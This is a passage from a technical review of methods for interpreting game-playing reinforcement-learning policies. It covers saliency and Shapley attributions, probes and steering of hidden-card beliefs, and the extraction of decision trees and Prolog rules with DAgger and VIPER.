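|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 91% | 39 |
| Up to half | 79% | 66% | 50% | 39 |
| Up to all | 68% | 47% | 33% | 29 |

Training with hidden colours made the policies weaker, but Wäldchen and colleagues still could not beat the middle policy, which they used for a tournament between saliency methods. At each turn, a method took the whole board as input and scored every piece by its importance to the move the policy would make with full information. The policy then chose its actual move knowing only the colours of the top-scoring half. The researchers ran 1,000 games between each pair of methods, assuming that a method which finds the important pieces will help the policy win.

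Three methods shared the top of the ranking:

- DeepShap passes credit backwards through the network by comparing each layer's values with a baseline.
- Guided Backpropagation uses a modified gradient.
- The Frank–Wolfe method searches for a small set of colours that keeps the policy's probability for its move about the same.

Plain gradients did worse, as did LRP and DeepTaylor, two other methods that pass scores backwards through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest this may be because the noisy copies are not valid boards.

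Winning games is only an indirect sign of a good explanation, so the researchers also ran a test with known answers. They collected 500 boards on which the policy was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The policy presumably favored the move because three pieces were already in place for a line of four, so the test counted how many of those pieces were among each method's three top-scoring pieces. DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation did well again, as did plain gradients and LRP, which had weaker results in the tournament.

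The Frank–Wolfe method, one of the tournament's winners, did poorly. It often picked pieces that led the policy to the right move for a different reason. The tournament is flawed as a test of faithfulness because a method given the intended move can succeed by showing any pieces that make the policy repeat it, even if they didn't lead to the move originally.

The test with known answers is more convincing, but it covers only the easiest decisions in the game. It also assumes that the policy recognizes a line of four from the other three pieces, which is reasonable for a policy that finds a winning move 99% of the time.

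Another drawback of training with hidden inputs is that it produces a different policy. An explanation of the middle policy may not be true of the stronger one that was always given every colour. The method therefore suits someone about to train a policy better than someone who already has one to explain.

### Dividing the credit between clues

The tournament scored pieces one by one, but pieces and clues often matter only in combination. In the "1–2" pattern, the 1 (a + b = 1) and the 2 (a + b + c = 2) together prove that c is a mine, but neither does alone. Each clue therefore seems to deserve all the credit if we test it by removing it from the pair, and none if we test it by adding it to an empty set of clues.

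Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, resolve this by averaging over all the combinations. Suppose there are d inputs, and v(S) is the result when only the inputs in the set S are known. The credit for input i is

φ_i = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages the effect of adding i over the sets of each size, then averages those results over the d possible sizes. The factor 1/d makes the credits add up to the difference between knowing all the inputs and knowing none. Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit with this property and three others: inputs with identical effects get equal credit, inputs with no effect get none, and the credits for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted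 sum of the credits in each.

Applying the formula to the two clues requires choosing what v measures. It could be 1 when the known clues prove that c is a mine and 0 otherwise, or it could be the probability that c is a mine, assuming all eight ways of filling a, b and c are equally likely before any clue.

| Known clues | Proof that c is a mine | Probability that c is a mine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 |
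| Only the 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we measure whether the numbers prove a mine at c, the 1 gets ½ × [(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1/2 of the credit, and so does the 2. If we measure the probability of a mine at c instead, the 1 gets ½ × [(1/2 − 1/2) + (1 − 2/3)] = 1/6 and the 2 gets ½ × [(2/3 − 1/2) + (1 − 1/2)] = 1/3. The 2 gets more because it raises that probability even on its own. Both results are correct for the measure used.

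Shapley values also handle redundant evidence. Suppose another revealed 1 touches c and no other hidden cell, so it proves by itself that c is a mine. The remaining clues still prove this if any one of the three is removed, so a method that removes one input at a time would score all three zero. If the measure is whether the clues prove that c is a mine, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the new clue and 1/6 for each of the others.

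These numbers depend on the logic of the board, not on any policy. To explain a policy, v(S) must be the probability that the policy makes its move given only the inputs in S. Computing that probability means removing the other inputs, which again raises the problem of how to remove them.

Beechey and colleagues average the policy's probability over all the situations the policy actually meets in which the known inputs have the same values. This avoids impossible boards, but it can give credit to inputs that the policy ignores. In their example, a car passes two road signs. The first has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows only the arrows, but an observer could predict its turns equally well from the distances, so the arrow and the distance each get a credit of 0.25.

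One can avoid this by drawing values for the unknown inputs independently from other situations. An input that the policy never uses then gets no credit. But this produces combinations that never occur, such as an arrow pointing right with a distance of 2 miles, or Minesweeper clues that contradict each other. So one must either credit informative inputs that the policy doesn't use or run the policy on impossible situations.

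Beechey and colleagues also criticize the Connect Four study by Wäldchen and colleagues on this point. Wäldchen and colleagues calculated Shapley values for their policies too, but got better results when they left out cases with more than half of the colours hidden, because the policies' moves were nearly random in those cases. Without these cases, the values no longer satisfy all the conditions that justify using them, and they may miss inputs that matter only when most of the others are hidden.

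### A move, its result and a forecast

Beechey and colleagues explained a Minesweeper policy trained with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action by trial and error. The 4×4 board has about 175,000 possible states. The policy lost a point if it opened a mine, which ended the game, and scored zero for every other move.

They calculated three sets of Shapley values for each board. The behaviour values divide up the probability of the policy's move. The outcome values divide up the policy's expected reward, by measuring how much worse it would do if it couldn't see some of the squares on this board but saw everything afterwards. The prediction values divide up an estimate of that reward, without taking into account whether the squares affect what the policy does.

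The clue that determined the position of the second mine got the most credit for both the policy's move and the outcome. The values for prediction have a different pattern, in which opened squares raise the estimate and unopened squares lower it, because a board with more unopened squares usually leaves more doubt about where the mines are.

The clues on such a small board are closely related, so the policy might have relied on other squares that usually accompany the most credited clue, as with the arrows and the distances. One could test this by comparing its moves on legal boards that differ in that clue and as little else as possible.

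Beechey and colleagues checked one of their own interpretations. On one board, the unopened squares that hid mines had negative values for outcome. They guessed that seeing a square as unopened makes the policy more likely to open it, which is harmful if it contains a mine. To test this, they calculated each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square. The contributions were positive, as the guess implies. They stress that the outcome values alone would not have justified this conclusion.

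The difference between behaviour and prediction is clearest in their version of Mastermind, where the player must find a hidden two-letter code of As and Bs. They explained an optimal policy that they had calculated, not one learned by trial and error. The code is AB, and the policy first guesses AA. It learns that one letter is correct, which leaves AB and BA, and guesses BA. The clue gets a large positive credit for behaviour because it leads to this guess. It gets a large negative credit for prediction because it is relatively bad news: if no letter had been correct, the code could only have been BB.

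Someone who used the values for prediction to explain the guess would think the clue had counted against it. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies analysed only an agent's estimate of future reward, which can't explain its moves. The same caution applies to the head in Generals.io, since it feeds the estimate of who will win.

Exact Shapley values are practical only for very small games. Sixteen squares have 65,536 subsets, and each subset requires an average over the states of the game. The 64 patches of the Generals.io board would have about 1.8 × 10^19 subsets. Sampling reduces the computation, but Wäldchen and colleagues still needed about 26,500 random orderings of the pieces to estimate a value to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. Each new board also needs a new sample.

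Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one network to estimate how the policy would act with some inputs unknown, and another to estimate the Shapley values for any state directly. They prove the estimates would be exact if the networks were flexible enough and training found the best possible solution. In practice, training rarely finds that solution, so anyone who uses the estimates also has to check both networks.

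## Can the policy's beliefs be read from its internal activations?

Saliency maps and Shapley values score how much each input influenced a move. They might show that a card-playing network's discard depended on a card the opponent had just picked up, but not what the network inferred from the pickup. If it did infer something about the opponent's hand, that information should be somewhere in its activations, and probing is a way to look for it.

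### Probing a rummy policy

One policy trained with reinforcement learning plays Indian rummy, a game with hidden cards. In the two-player game, each player holds 13 cards and tries to arrange them all into runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of the open pile, in full view, or an unseen card from the deck, then discards a card face up. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, first trained a network to imitate a strong search program, then trained it by reinforcement learning against two weaker programs. The final policy won 53.9% of its games against the program it had imitated.

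Mohan then probed the policy. The steps are much the same for any network:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Let it play, and save its activations at every decision. Mohan saved 256 numbers per decision, from the last layer before the outputs, over 6,000 games.
3. Label each decision with the fact to look for. Mohan used the opponent's actual hand, written as a 0 or a 1 for each of the 52 cards. The simulator stores the hand, but the policy never receives it.
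4. Train the probe to predict the label from the activations.
5. Test the probe on new games. Mohan held out a fifth of the games for this.

Mohan's probe was linear, which means that it gives card i the score

score_i = w_i · h + b_i

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w_i and the constant b_i. A nonlinear probe is usually a small network with one extra layer. It can find information in more complicated forms, but it can also compute more of the answer itself.

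Mohan compared the probe with card counting, which gives the same score to every card that could still be in the opponent's hand.

| Method | Share of the opponent's 13 cards among the 13 top scores | Chance that a held card outscores one not held |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25% | 50% |
| Card counting | 37% | 71% |
| Linear probe | 47% | 74% |

The probe finds about 6.1 of the 13 cards, compared with 4.8 for card counting. Mohan concludes that the network implicitly models the opponent's hand. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on what the probe was trained to predict and which baseline it should have to beat.

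### The true card, the right odds and the policy's belief

A probe for a hidden card could target the opponent's actual card, the correct Bayesian probability of each card, or the policy's own belief. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, the player holds the queen and faces a bet, so the opponent has either the king or the jack. Given how often this opponent bluffs, the correct probability of the king is 3/4. The policy's own belief could be 1/2, for example, if it has not learned that a bet suggests a strong card.

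If the label is the true card, the best possible probe is right only 75% of the time in this situation, by always predicting "king". A low score may therefore reflect chance in how the cards were dealt. A probe that outputs probabilities does best by assigning 3/4 to the king, and it can learn to do this as long as the activations record the queen and the bet. The bluffing rate then comes from the probe's training data, so the probe can be right about the odds even when the policy is wrong.

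Using the Bayesian probability as the label removes the randomness of the deal, but calculating it requires knowing the opponent's policy. The probe can also still learn the bluffing rate itself rather than read it from the activations.

Researchers cannot record the policy's own belief as a label, so they have to infer it from what the policy does. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet can call with one chip to win the three in the pot, so calling is profitable when the probability that the opponent holds the jack is above 1/4. A policy that believed the jack and the king were equally likely should always call, whereas with the correct belief of 1/4, calling and folding have the same expected value.

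*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) shows that the first two targets can give different results. The experiment trained a language model to predict text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states. A linear probe was then used to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. It was scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. One comparison model had a low R², yet the true state could still be read from its activations more often than chance. Another, which had seen all eight states as often as the main model had, came within about 0.08 of the main model's R². After enough text from one state, even a rough guess is nearly certain and nearly right.

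The same would happen in a game where play gradually reveals the hidden cards. Researchers should therefore score a probe separately on the moments when an ideal observer would still be unsure.

In Hanabi, researchers who know the partner's policy can calculate exact beliefs. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) compared these with the predictions of a separate belief network and with card counts that used only the literal content of hints. The network did considerably better than the counts but worse than the exact beliefs, especially late in the game. A probe of a Hanabi policy could be compared with the same card counts and exact beliefs.

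### What should a probe have to beat?

Three controls help separate what the network has learned from what the probe has learned. The most important is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the activations, the information was already available in the input, and the network may only have passed it on.

Another control is to probe an untrained copy of the network. Random weights still combine the inputs, which can make a fact easier for a linear probe to find. A high score on the untrained copy therefore comes from the network's design.

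The third is to shuffle the labels, for example by pairing the activations from each game with the hidden cards from another, and retrain the probe. It should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the probe may be relying on common cards or a leak between the training and test games.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows how much these controls can matter. X trained small transformers to predict sequences of symbols from a process with four hidden states, and varied how clearly the symbols revealed the state. Linear probes recovered the exact Bayesian beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78, which looks like a success. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities (0 is perfect).

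| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Partly | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and a probe given only the last four symbols did better than a probe on either network. The beliefs were easy to decode, but the probe results were not evidence that the network had learned them.

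In another test, X sorted the activations into four groups and checked whether movements between them matched those between the hidden states. With clear symbols, the error was 0.114, against 0.379 with shuffled labels. But the untrained network's error was almost as low, at 0.120, which a comparison with shuffled labels alone would not have revealed. Training gave a clear advantage only when the symbols were partly revealing, with an error of 0.221 against 0.271 for the untrained network.

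In the rummy study, the policy's input lists the cards that the opponent has taken from the open pile. The opponent must still hold any of these cards that it has not discarded, but card counting scores them no higher than the other possible cards. The probe finds only 1.3 more cards per hand than card counting does, so much of its advantage may come from copying this list. A linear probe on the raw input could also learn that an opponent who takes the seven of hearts often holds the six or the eight. Mohan reports no such probe, so the result shows that the activations retain information about the opponent's hand, but not that the policy inferred anything.

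### Poker hands in a sequence model

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, looked for beliefs about poker in a transformer similar to the language model GPT-2. It was a sequence model, not a policy trained for reward. It learned to fill in missing parts of the records of more than two million synthetic six-player Texas hold'em hands. Hand-coded players with varied styles generated the hands, using simulations to estimate their chances of winning.

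Kamel and colleagues first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. But the rank follows from the player's own cards and the shared cards on the table, all of which are in the record, so these probes test whether the activations contain facts about visible cards, not beliefs about hidden ones.

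They then hid every private hand except one player's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's chance of winning, as estimated by simulation. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates, accounting for about 35% of the variation. The chance of winning is closer to a belief because it depends on cards the player can't see. But strong visible cards raise that chance whatever the opponents hold, so a probe could do fairly well from those alone.

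Both results were best in the earliest layers. Kamel and colleagues suggest that the later layers keep only what the model needs to predict the next part of the record. Alternatively, the early activations may still be close to the raw cards, and the nonlinear probe may work out the rank from them. A probe on the raw cards would help decide between these explanations, but the main results include neither that nor a probe on an untrained network.

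### Does training for reward produce beliefs?

Tracking hidden facts directly helps a sequence model predict what comes next, which is what it is trained to do, whereas a policy trained for reward needs to track them only if doing so increases its reward.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how closely the memories of such policies match the correct beliefs. They used recurrent networks, which update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after every observation. They trained these by Q-learning on small one-player tasks and periodically estimated the mutual information between the hidden state h and the correct belief b:

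I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of h and b. The result is the number of bits that one reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are unrelated.

In one task, the agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor and must remember it until a junction 50 steps later. Knowing both the position and the sign exactly would take 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 earned the maximum reward. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between mutual information and reward was 0.82 in this task and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four others, some of which involved real uncertainty about the agent's position.

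High mutual information alone doesn't show that a network has computed a belief. The belief can be computed from the history, so a network that stored the whole history would also reach the maximum. Lambrechts and colleagues have better evidence from versions of the tasks with extra hidden variables that had no effect on reward. As training went on, the hidden states carried more information about the relevant beliefs and less about the irrelevant ones, so the networks were evidently not just storing everything.

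Research on animal learning has produced similar evidence. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied recurrent networks that learn to predict future reward from incomplete information, and found representations resembling beliefs in them.

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, found information about a hidden layout in the memory of agents trained to cross virtual houses without sight. The agents were given only their own position and the goal's location, but they reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never entered. A linear probe predicted from an agent's memory whether its last action had ended in a collision, with 98% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 memory values reached 96%.

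Wijmans and colleagues also took the memory of an agent that had finished a journey and copied it into a second agent. The second agent then made the same journey far better than it would have without the memory, and often skipped the first agent's detours. The memory therefore held information about the layout of the house in a form that another agent could use. That layout was hidden but fixed, whereas an opponent might bluff or change habits.

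The results are weaker in Skyjo, a card game in which players try to end with low cards and many of a player's own cards lie face down. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained two agents that combine a learned model of the game with search. One of them also had to predict the winner and the finishing order. Linear probes recovered the number of face-down cards well from both agents (R² of 0.75 to 0.85). But for the total value of those cards, R² was below zero for the agent without the extra predictions. The agent with them reached only 0.08 for its own hidden cards and 0.17 for its opponent's, although it won 75% of the games between the two.

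These small positive scores may not reflect beliefs about particular cards. The average Skyjo card is worth about 5 points, so the number of face-down cards alone gives a fair estimate of their total. The probes recovered that number well, so the scores are surprisingly low, which makes it hard to say what either agent had learned about hidden cards.

### Learning the score without the state

Reward can also fail to teach a hidden fact that the network could easily represent. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with hidden automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. In the parity task, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, there is a 50% chance that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it gets a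 reward of 1 only if the episode ends in an accepted state, such as "even".

The best possible success rate is exactly 3/4, because an agent that tracks parity always succeeds when it controls the last symbol and succeeds half the time when it doesn't. Random play succeeds half the time, or 67% of the best rate.

Allchin first confirmed that a recurrent network could represent the state by training one directly to output it. The network was always right, even in episodes four times longer than those in training. When the same kind of network learned only from reward, using a weak algorithm, it scored 66% of the best rate on parity, no better than random play. A linear probe did only one percentage point better than always guessing the most common state. A stronger algorithm, PPO, raised the score to about 80% and the probe's advantage to between 13 and 20 points.

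Allchin then trained agents on 153 new automata, using PPO. The measure was how far a probe got from the most-common-state guess to perfect accuracy:

recovery = (probe accuracy − accuracy of the guess) / (1 − accuracy of the guess)

An automaton counted as a failure if average recovery was below 0.5. The failures included 86 of the 103 permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. In parity, for example, an early 1 affects the result however many symbols follow. The other 50 automata have symbols that erase differences between earlier histories, so recent symbols often reveal the state, and only 20 of these automata failed.

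A possible reason is that the reward carries too little information about early choices in a permutation automaton. In parity, a single later random symbol makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, so the final reward hardly depends on the agent's earlier choices. A nonlinear probe found 103 of the same 106 failures, so the failures were not just cases where the state was encoded in a more complicated form.

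An agent can play badly whether or not the state can be read from its activations. In a task where the symbols had to end in 1000, the probe beat the guess by 62 points, but the agent earned only 41% of the best reward. In a task based on the check digits of product barcodes, the probe beat the guess by only 3 points, and the agent also played badly. High reward without the state was rare, as the agent earned at least 85% of the best reward in only 2 of the 106 failures.

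That combination is rare, which gives some reason to expect that a policy that plays very well represents hidden facts internally. But these tasks have no opponents, and the visible symbols always determine the state, so the tasks are more like deducing where the mines are in Minesweeper than guessing a poker hand.

### Changing a belief and watching the move

A probe with good controls can show that a belief is present, but showing that the policy uses it takes an intervention. One kind, called steering, adds a vector to the activations:

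h′ = h + αv

The vector v is usually the probe's weights for the chosen fact, and α sets the strength of the change. Patching instead replaces some activations with ones saved from another situation. X applied this to the sequence models and found that patching in an activation from a different hidden state changed the prediction more than patching in one from the same state. The difference was large when the symbols were clear and almost zero when they were unclear.

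In Kuhn poker, we can predict precisely how steering should affect the policy's moves. Suppose we steer it towards "the opponent holds the jack" after the opponent bets. With the queen, the policy should call more often. With the king, it should call anyway, and with the jack it should still fold, because the jack loses to either card the opponent could actually hold. If steering makes the policy call with the jack too, the steering has probably just made calling more likely in general. Steering with a random vector of the same length provides another check, since any large disturbance could change the move.

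*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an intervention of this kind on Othello-GPT, a sequence model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers altered the model's activations until a probe decoded a board that differed from the real one at a chosen square. The model's predicted moves then shifted towards those legal on the altered board.

The best evidence from an agent trained for reward comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a recurrent agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The labels came from the agent's later moves. The probes did far better than similar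 probes on the raw board, although each used only the 32 activations for a single square. Their predictions also improved when the agent had extra computation time before moving.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with those from random vectors of similar magnitude.

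| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | With random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the agent's plan guides its moves. The trained vectors did better than the random ones in every layer, although the random ones worked surprisingly often and their success varied widely between attempts. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later read a Sokoban agent's plans from individual parts of its network, without a probe. But a Sokoban player sees the whole board, so the experiments changed a plan, not a belief about hidden information.

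Allchin also steered the automaton agents, with mixed results. In one task where the state was easy to decode, changing the encoded state produced the predicted move in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random vectors. Two of the five runs did no better than random, although the probe could read the state. The effect was more consistent, at 32% to 68%, in seven agents with extra training to predict hidden or upcoming information.

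### From beliefs to actions in language models

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied each step from observations to actions in three games with hidden information. They tested general-purpose language models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss) rather than policies trained to play these games.

In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B and receive points that depend on both choices. The opponent follows a fixed mixed strategy that the model must infer. The second game is a version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards. In the third, The Chameleon, players give clues about a secret word, and one player who doesn't know the word tries to blend in.

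Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to predict hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card, from the model's activations just before it chose its action. They also asked the model for these facts directly. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a different and weaker way of reading the activations.

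Linear models trained on the raw game information predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probes did, since counting past choices is enough. They stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the equilibrium strategy, which both require more calculation. The language model had done some of that calculation in its activations.

To test how beliefs change over time, Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the decoded odds with the change Bayes' rule requires. In the Kuhn poker example, a bet should raise the odds of the king against the jack from 1:1 to 3:1. The correlation between the decoded and correct changes in log odds fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the simple game and by turn 3 in the other two. In the simple game, Llama's early changes were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

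Steering had a limited effect. In the simple game, it moved the models' choices towards the predicted ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In Kuhn poker, gpt-oss stayed close to chance.

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated the best reply to the opponent's strategy, as decoded by the probe, in the simple game. This reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. They call this a belief–action gap. But raw counts of the opponent's past choices predict that strategy almost as well as the probe does, so a player using only those counts should also have beaten the models. The result shows that the models neglect useful information, but it is less clear that they hold an accurate belief and fail to act on it.

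When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models changed their actions much more but didn't consistently earn more points, even when the beliefs were correct.

None of these studies steers a belief about an opponent's hidden cards in a policy trained for reward. The rummy policy would be a good one to try this on, since Mohan has released the code. One could find turns when the policy is about to discard the eight of hearts but has another discard almost as good. Adding the probe's vectors for the six and seven of hearts should then make the policy keep the eight, because that card would complete the opponent's run. The same change should have little effect when the choice is between two black cards.

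## How is a trained policy rewritten as if-then rules?

A set of if-then rules can stand in for a whole policy in a form that a person can read and run, whereas saliency maps and probes each describe only part of it. Researchers usually obtain the rules by imitation. They record the trained policy's moves in many situations and fit a simpler model to the records, such as a decision tree, an ordered list of rules or a small program. Fitting requires only the policy's moves, not its activations, so the simpler model describes what the policy does and can only suggest how.

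### Decision trees and the DAgger loop

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, each comparing one input feature with a cutoff. In Kuhn poker, the first question might be whether there is a bet to answer, and the second whether the player holds the king. Each path ends at a leaf that specifies a move, so each path is an if-then rule. CART, the standard algorithm for fitting trees, repeatedly picks the question that best separates situations where the trained policy chooses different moves.

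The obvious training data are the teacher's own games. But the student will make mistakes, and a mistake can lead to situations that never occur in the teacher's games. The student has no examples to go on there, so one error leads to others. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this by collecting examples from the student's play. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced it and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The loop has five steps:

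1. Fit a student to the teacher's moves in the teacher's games.
2. Let the student play, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Record the move the teacher would make in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and fit a new student.
5. Repeat from step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the training data gradually shift towards the situations the student reaches in its own play.

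Extracted rules can fail without the DAgger loop. Garrido-Merchán fitted rules to a policy for LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. Rules fitted only to the teacher's flights matched the teacher's moves more often as they became more detailed, but the lander crashed at every level of detail, with scores between −467 and −240. With DAgger, the most detailed rules scored 155, against the teacher's 221. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed arm, DAgger made almost no difference because small errors tend to correct themselves.

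### VIPER and the cost of a wrong move

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, although some wrong moves are harmless and others lose the game. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced a remedy called VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It gives each situation s a weight, which *MAVIPER* (2022) writes as

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the reward the teacher can expect from situation s onwards. Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it makes move a and then plays as usual. The weight is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) among the available moves, which is the expected reward the teacher would lose by making the worst move. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but draws examples in proportion to their weights before fitting each tree. At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best. For a teacher that provides only action probabilities,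 Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as Q.

Kuhn poker illustrates a drawback of the weighting in games with hidden information. Suppose again that the opponent bets with every king and with one jack in three. A player who faces the bet loses one chip by folding, and wins or loses two by calling.

| Card held | Average result of calling | Result of folding | VIPER weight |
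|---|---|---|---|
| King | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Queen | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Jack | −2 | −1 | 1 |

As before, calling and folding do equally well with the queen, so the weight is zero and VIPER never trains on this decision. That is sensible in a one-player task, where either move would do, but an opponent who noticed that the student always folded the queen could profit by bluffing more. VIPER can therefore skip training on decisions where a mixed strategy matters.

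On small tasks, VIPER's trees can be short enough to check completely. For a simplified version of the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues turned a network of 600 neurons into a tree of 31 nodes. An automatic checker took less than five seconds to find a flaw that appeared when the ball started on the right. Lengthening the paddle slightly fixed it. In this game and two other tasks, the trees performed as well as the original networks.

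Harder tasks need larger trees. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves, too many for a person to follow. Even with that limit, their tree for a simulated running robot scored 5,023, against the teacher's 8,898. They then pruned the trees, keeping a cut only if the smaller tree still scored well enough when they ran it. For a version of LunarLander, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 90% as high as the teacher, and one with 32 leaves scored 78% as high. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that VIPER doesn't guarantee the smallest tree for a given performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes another limitation of VIPER and its extensions, which is that the student will play badly if no tree of reasonable size fits the teacher well.

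### Growing an ordered list of rules

Garrido-Merchán's three-stage pipeline writes its rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The rules' conditions can refer to objects and relations, such as "the agent is facing the key", as well as to numbers.

In the first step, extraction, a program lists every situation that can arise and records the teacher's most probable move in each. A two-room puzzle with a key and a door has 16,944 such situations. When there are too many to list, the DAgger algorithm collects a sample of them instead.

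The second stage, induction, builds a list of rules one at a time. The program forms candidate rules by combining up to three extra conditions from a fixed vocabulary, and scores each candidate by how many situations it covers and how often it gives the teacher's move in them. It adds the best rule to the list and repeats the process on the remaining situations. The list ends with a default move. During play, the first rule whose conditions hold determines the move.

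In the third stage, expansion, the program tries adding, reordering or deleting rules, and keeps an edit only if the score improves. These edits improve play but can make the list a less accurate explanation of the teacher's policy. When the teachers were only partly trained, the expanded lists outscored them in all 15 runs. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". The list as it stood before expansion is therefore a better guide to what the teacher learned.

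Readable rules make such repairs easier. In a small trial, the language model Claude found that a rule for walking to the key didn't apply next to the door, so an agent standing there without the key got stuck. Claude's proposed edits, one or two per list, raised three lists to the best possible score.

The pipeline's main test was DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 teachers on 8×8 grids and extracted a list from each, with a median of nine clauses. One of the lists has eight, which amount to the following:

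1. If there is a path to the goal, take the next step along it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door and carrying the key, open the door.
4. If facing the door, open it.
5. If there is a path to the key, take the next step along it.
6. If there is a path to the door, take the next step along it.
7. If the cell ahead is blocked, turn right.
8. Otherwise, use the "open" action.

The first rule applies only once the door is open, because until then there is no path to the goal. The third rule is redundant because the fourth gives the same move without the key. Someone who reads each rule separately can easily conclude, wrongly, that the policy checks for the key before trying the door.

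Garrido-Merchán then tried the lists unchanged on grids of other sizes and compared them with two kinds of decision tree. One kind used the same relations as the Prolog rules, and the other used coordinates, with questions such as "is the agent's column at least 5?" Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs, and faster solutions score higher.

| Player | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid (training size) | 16×16 grid |
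|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relations | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relations | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

The trees that used relations transferred as well as the Prolog rules, so the successful transfer came from the relational vocabulary rather than the choice between rules and trees. The coordinate trees were also much larger, with a median of more than 350 leaves, compared with 17 or fewer for the other trees.

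The rules show where the agent is heading, but not how the network finds the way. For example, "take the next step along a path" relies on a shortest-path search that Garrido-Merchán wrote by hand.

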